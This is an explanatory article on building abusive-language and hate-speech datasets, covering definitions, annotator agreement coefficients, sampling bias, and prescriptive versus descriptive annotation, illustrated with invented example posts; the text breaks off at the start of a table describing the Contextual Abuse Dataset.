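# How to label abusive language for datasets: guidelines, annotators, and the problem of irony and intent

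## What abusive-language datasets are and how agreement on labels is measured

An abusive-language dataset is a collection of texts, mostly social media posts and comments, each labelled as abusive or not and often with the kind of abuse it contains. Abusive language covers hate speech, harassment, personal attacks and similar hostile language. The labels come from annotators, who were people for most of the field's history and are now sometimes language models. Developers train detection software on the labelled texts, and researchers test such software by comparing its output with the labels. If a label is wrong, the software can learn the mistake, and repeating it will then be counted as correct in the test.

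In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 public datasets and identified three uses for systems trained on them. Platforms use these systems to moderate content, usually by having software filter posts and pass some to human moderators, of whom Facebook had more than 15,000 in 2020. Social scientists use the systems to measure how common abuse is and study what drives it. A reliable detector could also help find victims who need support. The datasets range from 469 posts to 17 million. The largest usually come from agreements with platforms, while the small ones tend to be labelled by hand.

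### Hate speech, offensive language and abuse

The invented post "Damn bus is late again, and the driver is an idiot" is offensive because it contains a swear word. Offensive language is rude or upsetting to readers, whether or not it attacks anyone. The post is also abusive because it insults the driver. Hate speech is abuse directed at people because of a group identity such as race, religion or gender. The post doesn't refer to the driver's group, so it isn't hate speech. If it ended after "again", it would still be mildly offensive but would no longer abuse anyone. If it instead dropped the swear word and ended with "like everyone from that country", it would be hate speech even though it contained no swearing.

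An annotator who must label each post as hateful or not has to decide which of those differences counts, and real posts rarely make this easy. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) gives the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" as a hard case. The sentence generalises and may well be unfair, but whether it is hate speech depends on the definition in use and, where the definition is loose, on the reader.

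### From raw posts to a published label

Builders of abusive-language datasets collect posts from a platform. Because few posts are abusive, most builders choose posts by keyword, user, community or event, which is called purposive sampling. They write annotation guidelines, which contain the definitions, rules and examples that annotators are to follow. Several annotators then label each post, ideally without consulting one another, and the builders merge their answers into the label they publish.

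In *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), Wang, Caines and Hutchings surveyed 135 datasets and found only 13 that relied on one annotator per text at some stage. In 47, every annotator labelled every text. Other dataset builders divide the texts among a larger pool of annotators, most often assigning two to each text.

The most common way to merge labels is a majority vote, which keeps the label that most annotators chose. In its simple form, 48 of the datasets use it. If two annotators label a post "hateful" and one labels it "not hateful", the post goes into the dataset as hateful, and anyone who sees only the merged label cannot tell it from a post on which all three agreed. A vote can also produce no majority, because two annotators can tie, and with three possible labels three annotators can each choose a different one. Builders of 27 datasets bring in an extra annotator from outside the original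 pool, and those of eight hold meetings to discuss disagreements. Both methods are called adjudication. Nine datasets leave out the disputed posts, which makes the data cleaner but the task easier than real moderation, where systems also encounter ambiguous posts.

Wang and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes there is a true label worth having and that the annotators' consensus reflects it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a post that a tired annotator misread, but much less obviously so for the sentence about refugees.

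### The Davidson corpus

The dataset in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) is a useful example because later experiments relabelled parts of it. The team wanted to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive, which earlier work had tended to lump together. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. The search found 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From these, the team drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained lexicon terms.

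Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, sorted each tweet into one of three categories: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. They worked from a definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it. The definition covered language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to insult, humiliate or demean its members, so it depended partly on the writer's intent. Workers were also told that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Three or more workers coded each tweet, and the majority decision became its label. Tweets without a majority received no label, which left 24,802 labeled tweets.

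Workers labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech by majority vote and 1.3% unanimously. For offensive language, the figures were 76% and 53%. They agreed least on hate speech, the label the project was designed to study. The vote was unanimous for about a quarter of the tweets labelled hate speech, compared with about 70% of those labelled offensive.

Davidson and colleagues doubted some of the labels, which workers had apparently assigned after only skimming the tweets. One tweet that complained about a sports team's racist name was labeled hate speech, probably because the name is a slur. A classifier the researchers trained on the corpus did well overall but poorly on hate speech. It found 61% of the tweets labeled hate speech, and fewer than half of the tweets it flagged as hate speech had that label. It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of this shortfall is due to the classifier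 and how much to the labels.

### Counting agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same text the same label. The obvious measure is the percentage of texts on which they match. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 100 posts as hateful or not:

| | Ben: hateful | Ben: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ana: not hateful | 10 | 80 | 90 |
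| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Ana and Ben both label 5 of the 100 posts hateful and 80 not hateful, so their agreement is 85%. Most of this agreement would be expected by chance. Ana calls 10% of posts hateful and Ben 15%. If both had labeled at random at those rates, they would both have said "hateful" on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of posts and "not hateful" on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%, for a total of 78% agreement.

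Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how much the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

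The drop occurs mostly because the hateful label is rare. If each annotator had labeled about half the posts hateful and they had still agreed on 85, chance agreement would have been about 50% and kappa about 0.70. Some researchers regard the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think the low score is deserved. When one label is very common, annotators can agree most of the time without distinguishing anything, so their agreement on the rare label matters more. Ana labeled ten posts hateful and Ben fifteen, but they agreed on only five hateful posts.

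Correcting for chance would also lower the agreement score for the Davidson corpus. CrowdFlower gave the score as 92%, and Davidson and colleagues report no kappa. About three quarters of the tweets have the same label, so two workers labeling at random in the final proportions would agree on roughly six tweets in ten. The shares of tweets on which all workers agreed add up to about 66%.

Cohen's formula covers two annotators. For larger groups, many researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which is based on the share of annotator pairs that agree on each post. If two of three annotators label a post "hateful" and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the post scores one third. The observed agreement is the average of these scores over all posts. Chance agreement is calculated from the whole group's pooled label shares, not from each annotator's own. Artstein and Poesio note that the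 name has caused a good deal of confusion, since Fleiss extended an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, and many papers that report a "kappa" for several annotators are using Fleiss' coefficient.

Pooling makes little difference for Ana and Ben, yielding 0.31 instead of 0.32, but it matters in principle. Suppose only Ben had called the fifteen disputed posts hateful. The annotators would still agree on 85 posts, but their disagreement would now be systematic. Cohen's kappa would rise to about 0.35, while the pooled coefficient would stay the same. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject Cohen's kappa for this reason. A score that rises with systematic disagreement is unsuitable for judging whether new annotators would produce the same labels. Artstein and Poesio agree about that use, but add that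 the gap between the two kinds of coefficient is usually small and shrinks as annotators are added.

Hayes and Krippendorff's own candidate is Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels had no relation to the texts. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a case in which two observers agree on six of ten items and alpha is only 0.095. For Ana and Ben, alpha is again 0.32. Alpha works for any number of annotators and when some labels are missing, which suits crowdsourcing, where nobody labels everything. It also works for ratings. On a 1-to-6 scale of offensiveness, a disagreement between 5 and 6 can count for less than one between 1 and 6.

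Alpha depends on the type of scale the analyst chooses. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five observers rated newspaper articles on a four-step scale. For the same ratings, alpha was 0.76 when the steps were treated as ranked and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories.

### What a score is worth

Krippendorff advises aiming for 1.000, treating 0.800 as reliable in most cases and accepting nothing under 0.667, according to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, which summarises the 2019 edition of his textbook. He has become stricter over time, and Artstein and Poesio quote him calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Another widely used scale, by Landis and Koch, is far more lenient. Ana and Ben's 0.32 would count as "fair" on that scale, whereas Krippendorff would reject their labels. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing such measures,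 no set of thresholds is universally accepted, and a score depends on class balance, the number of annotators and how fine the categories are, as well as on how carefully the labelling was done.

Agreement on hate speech labels often falls well below Krippendorff's threshold. Ross and colleagues, six researchers who knew the existing definitions, labelled 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis in rotating pairs and reached an alpha of 0.38. Vidgen and Derczynski found that low scores are common across the field, especially when annotators chose from more than two categories.

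Even an agreement score of 0.9 does not show that labels are correct, because annotators can consistently make the same mistake. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three things "reliable" can mean. Stability means that one annotator repeats the same labels on another day, replicability means that independent annotators reach the same labels from the same instructions, and accuracy means that labels match a trusted standard. Agreement coefficients measure replicability. Most projects cannot measure accuracy because a trusted standard rarely exists. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who tell the same story because they share a prejudice. Something similar may have happened in the Davidson corpus, where workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but demeaning words for women as only offensive. Davidson and colleagues attributed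 this to social bias, which raises agreement when annotators share it.

Dataset builders can also inflate an agreement score without meaning to. Krippendorff warns against recruiting annotators who are close acquaintances, training them in undocumented ways, or letting them discuss difficult cases before agreement is measured. Such discussions may well produce better labels, and the builders of 24 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey held them, but a coefficient computed afterwards no longer shows whether strangers would choose the same labels using the written guidelines. A high coefficient also doesn't guarantee good training data. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which software learned well from noisy labels when the disagreements were random, but badly from fairly consistent labels when the disagreements followed a pattern.

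All of these coefficients fall when annotators disagree, but researchers are divided over whether disagreement is a flaw. Some think it is, and that a single written standard should remove it (prescriptive annotation). Others think it shows how differently people read the same words, so they want annotators to give their own judgement (descriptive annotation) and datasets to keep the differing labels.

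## Defining the task and choosing the texts

Dataset builders on both sides of that dispute must first decide what a dataset is for and which texts go into it. They largely agree on how to do this, and much of their shared advice goes back to Vidgen and Derczynski's 2020 review of 63 datasets.

Vidgen and Derczynski's review followed PRISMA, a standard protocol for systematic reviews. They searched two databases of academic papers and a preprint server for terms such as "hate", "troll" and "harass". Two researchers read the results, and a third checked every paper that either of them had picked and tried to obtain the data. The review includes only datasets that other researchers could download or request, so it leaves out data that platforms keep private. Its averages give a dataset of a few hundred posts the same weight as one of several million.

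Vidgen and Derczynski divide the work into four stages: defining the task, collecting the texts, annotating them and documenting the result. They end with five recommendations:

1. Design the dataset for a purpose, and consider how people will use the software that comes out of it.
2. Avoid texts whose main attraction is that they are easy to collect. Ask what biases the sampling method brings, and let the number of abusive examples the task needs determine the size.
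3. Choose clear categories with a basis in theory, and keep abuse of groups apart from abuse of individuals.
4. Develop the guidelines in rounds with the annotators, publish them, and prefer trained annotators to crowdworkers.
5. Report every step in a data statement, a structured description of the texts, authors, annotators and procedure.

The fourth recommendation lets dataset builders either aim for consistent labels or study how annotators' backgrounds affect the labels they give.

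Wang and colleagues extended the review to early 2025, covering 135 datasets in 36 languages, most of them from an online catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski started. They also cite two narrower reviews from 2024. Yu and colleagues found that, across 492 datasets, the groups the data covered often differed from those the builders meant to cover. Tonneau and colleagues found that too many of the texts in 75 datasets came from the United States and Britain. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, turned the advice into seven steps, from defining hate to merging the labels.

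Reviewers differ on whether the field should settle on common definitions. Poletto and colleagues, who reviewed 64 datasets in 2021, wanted shared frameworks and benchmarks. Wang and colleagues think that no single definition can capture all of hate speech, and that dataset builders should fit the definition to their purpose and write down their assumptions. Of the 135 datasets, 71 use a borrowed definition, 41 use one their builders wrote, and 23 have no reported definition.

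### Purpose and categories

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a platform, which may want a broad definition to keep its users safe, with a law enforcement agency, which should act only on clearly punishable posts. The same post can deserve different labels in datasets built for each. Vidgen and Derczynski make a similar point about reusing data, noting that data on racism is more than a profanity filter needs and that data on aggression may work badly for detecting sexism.

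Abuse of individuals and abuse of groups also raise different questions. For the insulted bus driver, it matters whether the writer knows him and whether the insults keep coming. Researchers on bullying care about both, but a single post rarely reveals either. For abuse of "everyone from that country", it matters which groups count and where each begins and ends, for example whether racism includes prejudice about caste. Vidgen and Derczynski think software trained on a mixture of the two is unlikely to be usable. But the two can be hard to tell apart. A female politician may receive more insults than her male colleagues without any of the posts mentioning that she is a woman. An annotator who reads them one at a time will label each as a personal attack, even if her gender is the reason for all of them.

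Builders must also decide how fine the categories should be. The coarsest option is a yes-or-no label such as "abusive". A builder can narrow that to one kind of abuse or to abuse of one group, or ask annotators to record the target, strength and type of statement together. Social scientists tend to favour detail, but every added distinction leaves fewer examples in each category. Three targets, three strengths and four types of statement make 36 combinations, so 1,000 abusive posts would supply about 28 examples of each even if they were evenly spread, which they never are. Annotators must also be able to tell the categories apart.

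Wang and colleagues found 34 datasets with a yes-or-no label and 54 with a hierarchy, in which annotators usually answer a yes-or-no question first and then more detailed ones. In another 24, annotators chose one of several exclusive categories. This format forces an arbitrary choice when a post attacks Muslim women, because the post could go under religion or gender. Only four datasets let annotators tick several labels from a flat list.

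### Building a definition from parts

Khurana and colleagues, a team that included a criminal lawyer and a communication scientist, don't offer a definition of hate speech. They offer five decisions from which builders can assemble one. Their worked example is a dataset for finding posts on a platform that break Dutch hate speech law:

| Criterion | What the builders decide | Choice for the Dutch task |
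|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Which groups count | Race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, physical or mental disability |
| Dominance | Whether attacks on a society's dominant group count | Yes, in the same way as others |
| Speaker | Whether it matters who is speaking | Annotators note a political or artistic context, but the post can still be hate speech |
| Reference to the group | What ties the abuse to the group | A stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur |
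| Possible consequence | How serious the effect must be | Incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination, or a group insult, except one based on gender |

Each decision becomes a question, and a "no" usually ends the process. For the invented post "Women are too stupid to drive", the annotator first asks whether the target is on the list, and gender is. Under the dominance rule, the annotator only has to remember not to treat men and women differently. The post names the group and repeats a stereotype about it, so it passes the reference test too. It doesn't incite violence, hatred or discrimination, but it does insult a group, so the annotator then asks whether the insult is based on race, religion or philosophy of life, sexual orientation or disability. Gender is missing from this shorter list, so the annotator labels the post "not hate speech".

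The same sentence about Catholics would be hate speech. The original would arguably be hate speech too if it added "and should lose their licences", because it would then call for discrimination. Khurana and colleagues concede that the exclusion of gender is debatable and that the list takes a narrow view of LGBTQ+ people. They kept both because the task is to apply Dutch law as it stands. A dataset builder who finds the result absurd can change one row of the table without changing the others.

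The method also works for researchers who want annotators' own views, such as which groups they regard as possible victims of hate speech. These researchers can drop the list of groups and ask whether the abuse is aimed at a specific group or a member of one, while keeping the questions about references and incitement. Because annotators answer each question separately, the researchers can see whether two people disagreed about the group or about how serious the post was, which they could only guess from a single "hateful or not" label.

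Khurana and colleagues compared the definitions behind 20 English datasets against their criteria. None of the definitions mentioned the speaker, and most did not specify how the abuse must be connected to the group. The definition used for the Davidson corpus also did not specify the target groups. It is less clear how much the criteria help, since Khurana and colleagues offer their two tasks as illustrations and report no annotation experiment. They also admit that a definition cannot set the threshold for every case. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both incite violence, and annotators will need examples to know whether the first counts.

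### Taking the definition from law

Dataset builders can also adopt definitions that governments or platforms already enforce. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, collected eleven: two sections of the Canadian Criminal Code, four human rights codes from Canadian provinces and territories, and the hateful conduct policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok. Ten law students then judged posts from five existing datasets. At least three students labelled each post "violates", "does not violate" or "unclear", and the majority decided the final label. Students who found a violation also marked which definitions the post violated and explained why.

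Only 22 of the 488 posts (4.5%) violated any of the definitions, and another 28 were unclear. The new labels differed most from the original ones in datasets about subtle prejudice. Of 20 posts from a dataset of implicit hate speech, nine were originally labelled hateful, but the law students found no violation in any of them. One post asked how anybody could lend money to a person who might be deported at will. Luo and colleagues call this discrimination against immigrants but not hate speech in law, which they think requires directly insulting, dehumanising or humiliating someone because of a protected attribute.

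In the first round, the students reached an alpha of 0.623, well above the 0.38 of Ross and colleagues' six researchers but below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. We can't credit the whole improvement to the legal definitions, because the posts, the language and the label options also differed, and the students had legal training, relevant case law and a law professor supervising them.

One difficulty with using legal definitions is that they differ between countries. Belgian law, for example, protects groups defined by language, but Dutch law doesn't. Annotators must also use judgement to apply the law to a post, and in court other people make that judgement. Legal definitions are also so strict that very few posts meet them. Luo and colleagues had to ask law students to rewrite harmless posts until they broke the rules, and still ended up with only 165 violations among 704 posts. A system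 trained on these posts would learn partly from hate speech that the students had invented.

### Why the share of abusive posts matters

Anyone who builds a dataset from ordinary posts will find few abusive ones. Vidgen and Derczynski estimate that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online talk, depending on the community. In the datasets they reviewed, the share of abuse averaged 36.7% and ranged from 1% to 100%.

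The difference changes what a test score means. Two measures matter here. Recall is the share of abusive posts that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are really abusive. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 10% of all other posts. Its results on 10,000 posts depend on the mix:

| | 36.7% abusive | 1% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 3,670 | 100 |
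| Correctly flagged | 3,303 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 633 | 990 |
| Precision | 84% | 8% |

In general,

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, p is the share of posts that are abusive, and f is the share of other posts that the classifier wrongly flags. The classifier in the table is equally good in both columns. When abuse is rare, though, the 10% of mistakes comes from a vastly larger pile of innocent posts, and eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. To get back to 84% precision at 1% abuse, the classifier would have to flag only about one innocent post in 570, where it now flags one in ten.

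A moderation team that bought this classifier because of its test score would find that it performed much worse than the score suggested. The problem would be more serious for a researcher using it to measure how common abuse is, because it would flag 10.8% of posts when only 1% were abusive.

The calculation assumes that recall and the rate of wrong flags stay the same outside the dataset. They usually don't, because raising the share of abuse in a dataset also changes the kinds of posts it contains.

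### Slurs, single authors and deleted posts

Dataset builders raise the share of abusive posts because random samples need so much labelling. If 1% of posts are abusive, finding 1,000 abusive posts means labelling about 100,000, which takes 300,000 labels with three annotators per post. Most builders therefore select posts that are more likely to be abusive. Wang and colleagues counted 73 datasets whose builders searched for keywords or hashtags, 26 that drew on comments sent to particular pages or accounts, and 25 that drew on posts by particular users. Builders of 47 datasets combined several methods.

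Keyword searches have the best-documented side effects. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked three datasets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. In the Davidson corpus, 24,563 of 24,783 tweets contained at least one listed word, which is to be expected because Davidson and colleagues found their tweets with a lexicon from the same source as the slurs. Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets contained none, so a classifier trained on the corpus has almost no examples of hatred expressed without slurs or swear words to learn from. The share of posts in the abusive or hateful category without a listed word was much higher in the other two datasets, at 74% in AbuseEval and 46% in the one by Founta and colleagues.

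The harmless tweets in the Davidson corpus are also unusual, because 3,992 of the 4,163 that workers judged neither hateful nor offensive contained a listed word. A test on this corpus is likely to overstate recall on ordinary posts, because the subtle abuse is missing, and to overstate how common wrong flags are, because nearly every harmless tweet contains a word that might mislead the classifier. Putting the test results into the formula with a more realistic share of abuse therefore won't give a reliable answer.

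Scores also fall when researchers test classifiers on a dataset other than the one they trained on. Yin and Zubiaga report that F1, a score that combines precision and recall, most often drops by 20 to 40 points out of 100 in such tests. Differing definitions explain some of that drop, but sampling also matters. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that published scores on popular datasets were much too high for realistic conditions. The bias that inflated them was most noticeable in datasets built with focused sampling, and it was stronger in datasets with more implicit abuse.

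Waseem and Hovy labelled a much-used set of tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Vidgen and Derczynski cite Wiegand and colleagues' finding that a single author wrote 99% of the racist tweets and that two authors wrote 70% of the sexist ones. If a researcher splits such a dataset at random, tweets by the same person end up in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then score well by learning one person's favourite topics and phrases, even if it has learned little about racism.

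Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language in social media content*, describe an experiment in which Arango and colleagues checked for this by testing two leading classifiers with no author in both the training and test data. Both classifiers' scores fell. When Arango and colleagues trained them on all of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on a different dataset, F1 was below 50%. They also found that one author wrote 96% of the racist tweets, not 99%. The two teams may have worked with different remnants of the dataset, which has been shrinking since its release.

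Waseem and Hovy's dataset shrinks over time because, like many dataset creators, they published only the labels and the tweets' ID numbers, so anyone who wants the texts must download them from the platform. This respects people's decisions to delete their posts, but every deletion removes an example from the dataset. Abusive posts disappear faster than others, and the crudest disappear first, so two researchers who download the same dataset a year apart can get different amounts and kinds of abuse. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset of replies to hate speech lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months.

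Datasets drawn from Twitter, now called X, have most of these problems. Of the 63 datasets in the 2020 review, 39 included tweets, mainly because Twitter made its data easy to collect. In Wang and colleagues' larger survey, 70 of 135 did. Tweets are short, so software trained on them may work less well on longer texts. Twitter's users were also younger and wealthier than the general population, and its moderators removed some of the most overt abuse, which remains visible on more permissive sites such as Gab and 4chan. Collecting data from those sites introduces a different bias. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so a classifier may learn to recognise a right-wing style of writing along with the hatred.

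Their main remedy is to mix methods and draw on several platforms, periods, places and kinds of user so that no single bias dominates. Dataset builders can also write texts themselves or have others write them. In one project, experts who work against hate speech composed hateful posts, and in another, schoolchildren acted out a cyberbullying scenario in class. Bhandari recommends generating examples with a language model when keyword searches can't find them, as with hateful sarcasm. Invented texts can cover rare kinds of abuse and are easier to share, but they reflect what their writers think abuse looks like.

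### Random samples

Until recently, hardly anyone had labelled enough ordinary posts to measure these effects directly. For *HateDay* (2024), a team led by Manuel Tonneau did so with a snapshot of every public tweet from 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million in all. The team excluded retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages, from Arabic to Turkish, and for each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

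In a later, larger study of the same snapshot, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets. For each language and country, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a probability proportional to the likes, replies and shares each tweet had received in its first ten minutes. The random tweets represent what people post, and the weighted ones come closer to what people see, so anyone building a "representative" dataset has to decide which of the two it should represent.

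The team hired 36 annotators, three for each language or country, all native or near-native speakers. Every annotator worked from Twitter's policy on hateful conduct and labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. To catch careless work, the researchers hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed any of them had to redo the batch. The majority vote decided each label, and the annotators discussed tweets without a majority. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50. The study's first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected some of the labels. This makes the hateful category more consistent, but it also means that one person's reading of the policy ultimately determined which tweets counted as hateful.

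On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, the imaginary classifier that finds 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would have a precision of about 2.6%. Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used open models, Google's Perspective API, and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. None combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but only a very small share of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Many of the other systems' wrong flags were offensive tweets that attacked no protected group. On average, such tweets made up 38% of those that the best system for each language scored highest.

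The same systems were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best system for each language scored as most hateful. Human moderators who read only that slice would read about 22 tweets for each hateful one they found, compared with about 345 if they read tweets at random. A test on a dataset with 36.7% abuse would not show how poorly the classifiers judged tweets on their own or how useful they could be for sorting them.

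Random sampling has limits too. The snapshot covers one day on one platform, and only languages that already had hate speech datasets. Its 1.6 million labels identified only about 2,000 hateful tweets, 84 of them in Indonesian. That is about 800 labels per hateful tweet, compared with roughly 50 in the Davidson corpus. Because random samples take so much labeling to find abuse, they make more sense for testing than for training. Builders can train on a purposive sample that contains enough abuse to learn from, then test on random posts by other authors.

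## The case for one written standard

Once builders have chosen their texts, they have to decide whose judgement the labels will record. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named the two options prescriptive and descriptive annotation, and proposed that builders commit to one of them before labelling starts. (NLP, natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They don't think either is better in itself. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ should use descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own opinions, while an engineer enforcing a company's content policy should use prescriptive annotation, which has annotators apply that policy.

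They object to datasets that fall between the two paradigms. Of the 11 English datasets they rated, two fitted neither paradigm, and both are among the most used in the field. Workers labelling the Davidson corpus had a short definition that depended partly on the writer's intent. Annotators of Waseem and Hovy's tweets had eleven detailed criteria, but one was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. If two annotators disagree about a hashtag, nobody can tell whether one of them misread the criterion or they hold different opinions. The labels are then too inconsistent for training a system to enforce a rule and too muddled to serve as a survey of opinion.

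### Why builders want one standard

The simplest argument for prescriptive annotation comes from moderation. If two people post the same sentence in the same circumstances and a platform removes only one of the posts, it has treated them unfairly, whatever its policy is. Large platforms write long policies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. The Facebook moderators' guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. A classifier that enforces such a policy has to learn it from posts that annotators labelled according to the policy rather than their own opinions.

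A written standard also helps researchers check whether a platform enforces its rules. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label tweets using Twitter's policy, then looked the tweets up five months later and found that about 80% of the hateful ones were still online. If the annotators had labelled whatever they personally found hateful, Twitter could have replied that the tweets broke none of its rules.

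People can also challenge a written standard. Anyone who reads Khurana and colleagues' criteria for Dutch law can see that an insult to women as a group doesn't count as hate speech, and can object. The workers who labelled the Davidson corpus were similarly lenient about demeaning words for women, but no one had written that down, and Davidson and colleagues noticed it only when they examined the labels afterwards. People can challenge a standard this way only if it is public, and platforms often keep the details private. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so when Majumdar and colleagues tested language models on its policy, they had to fill in the details with rules from Hive, an outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

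A shared standard makes disagreement easier to interpret. Röttger and colleagues describe such disagreement as a "call to action", because it means either that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Dataset builders can then correct the error or rewrite the guidelines. This makes agreement coefficients a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. When annotators give their own opinions instead, a low kappa may come from carelessness or from honest differences, and the score alone can't show which.

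### One rule in two versions

Builders draft definitions before anyone labels anything. Suppose a team is building a dataset for a platform that bans religious hate speech, and starts with this rule:

> **Version 1.** Label a post as hate speech if it expresses hostility towards a religious group.

The team then adds examples. Vidgen and Derczynski recommend both plain examples, which illustrate a concept, and edge cases that only just count as abuse. At this stage the team has thought only of plain ones, such as a post calling Catholics vermin.

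The team then runs a pilot in which three annotators independently label the same 200 real posts. They disagree on 30. The team calculates kappa and sorts the 30 posts by reason for disagreement. Some disagreements come from slips, such as missing a post's second sentence. Twelve of the posts attack a religion's teachings, including "Their religion belongs in the Middle Ages." Two annotators called this hate speech because they took hostility to a religion as hostility to its followers. The third thought it was about doctrine and attacked nobody. Both readings fit the rule, so more training won't help. A majority vote would have labelled the post hate speech and hidden the ambiguity in the rule.

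The team discusses the twelve posts with the annotators and rewrites the rule:

> **Version 2.** Label a post as hate speech if it insults, threatens or demeans people because of their religion. Criticism of a religion's teachings, texts or practices is not hate speech, however harsh.
>
> *Not hate speech:* "Their religion belongs in the Middle Ages."
>
> *Hate speech:* "Their religion belongs in the Middle Ages, and so do they."

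All three annotators should now label the original post "not hate speech", including the two who still find it hateful. They may be right, since people do attack a religion as a way of attacking its believers. But the team has made a choice on the platform's behalf, and critics can now dispute a specific sentence in the guidelines. Version 2 still leaves some posts unclear. "Nobody with a brain believes that stuff" insults believers through their belief, and annotators would probably disagree again in a second pilot. The team must also relabel the posts from the first pilot if it wants to keep them, or the dataset will contain labels from both versions.

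*Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) draws almost the same line for politics. Under its guidelines, calling supporters of gun control stupid is abuse of a group, but calling gun control itself stupid is not. Five annotators worked in several rounds and refined the guidelines between rounds. Because they each labelled alone and discussed general problems, such as where abuse of a group ends, more than individual tweets, their agreement score avoids much of the inflation that Krippendorff warns about.

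### What pilots achieve

Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, had six annotators sort hateful posts into five types, such as stereotype, conspiracy theory and dehumanising language. In a pilot of 500 posts, the annotators had trouble telling stereotypes from misinformation. The team discussed the disagreements and wrote decision rules for overlapping cases. In the main phase, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was about 0.915. That is exceptionally high for this field, but the annotators saw only hateful posts, so they never had to decide whether a post was hateful, which is what annotators usually disagree about.

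For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a dataset in Hindi, English and Telugu, three annotators per post marked the words that made it hateful. They had detailed guidelines from the start, but agreement in the first rounds was 61–80%. Agreement rose after the annotators had extra guidance sessions and labelled the dataset again. The gain may come partly from a better understanding of the task and partly from seeing the same posts twice. Measuring how much the guidelines contributed would require new annotators working from the final version.

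### The Contextual Abuse Dataset

Röttger and colleagues rated two of their 11 datasets "very aligned" with the prescriptive paradigm. One is the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), which Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Introducing CAD*. They built it from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic communities called subreddits. They sampled by community because keyword searches can bias a dataset towards particular topics and authors. They found 117 subreddits likely to contain abuse and kept 16, dropping those that were inactive, had a clear political ideology or targeted a single group. From these they sampled 1,394 posts with 23,762 comments, which made 26,550 entries because annotators labelled post titles and bodies separately.

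The guidelines have three categories of abuse and three of harmless text:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
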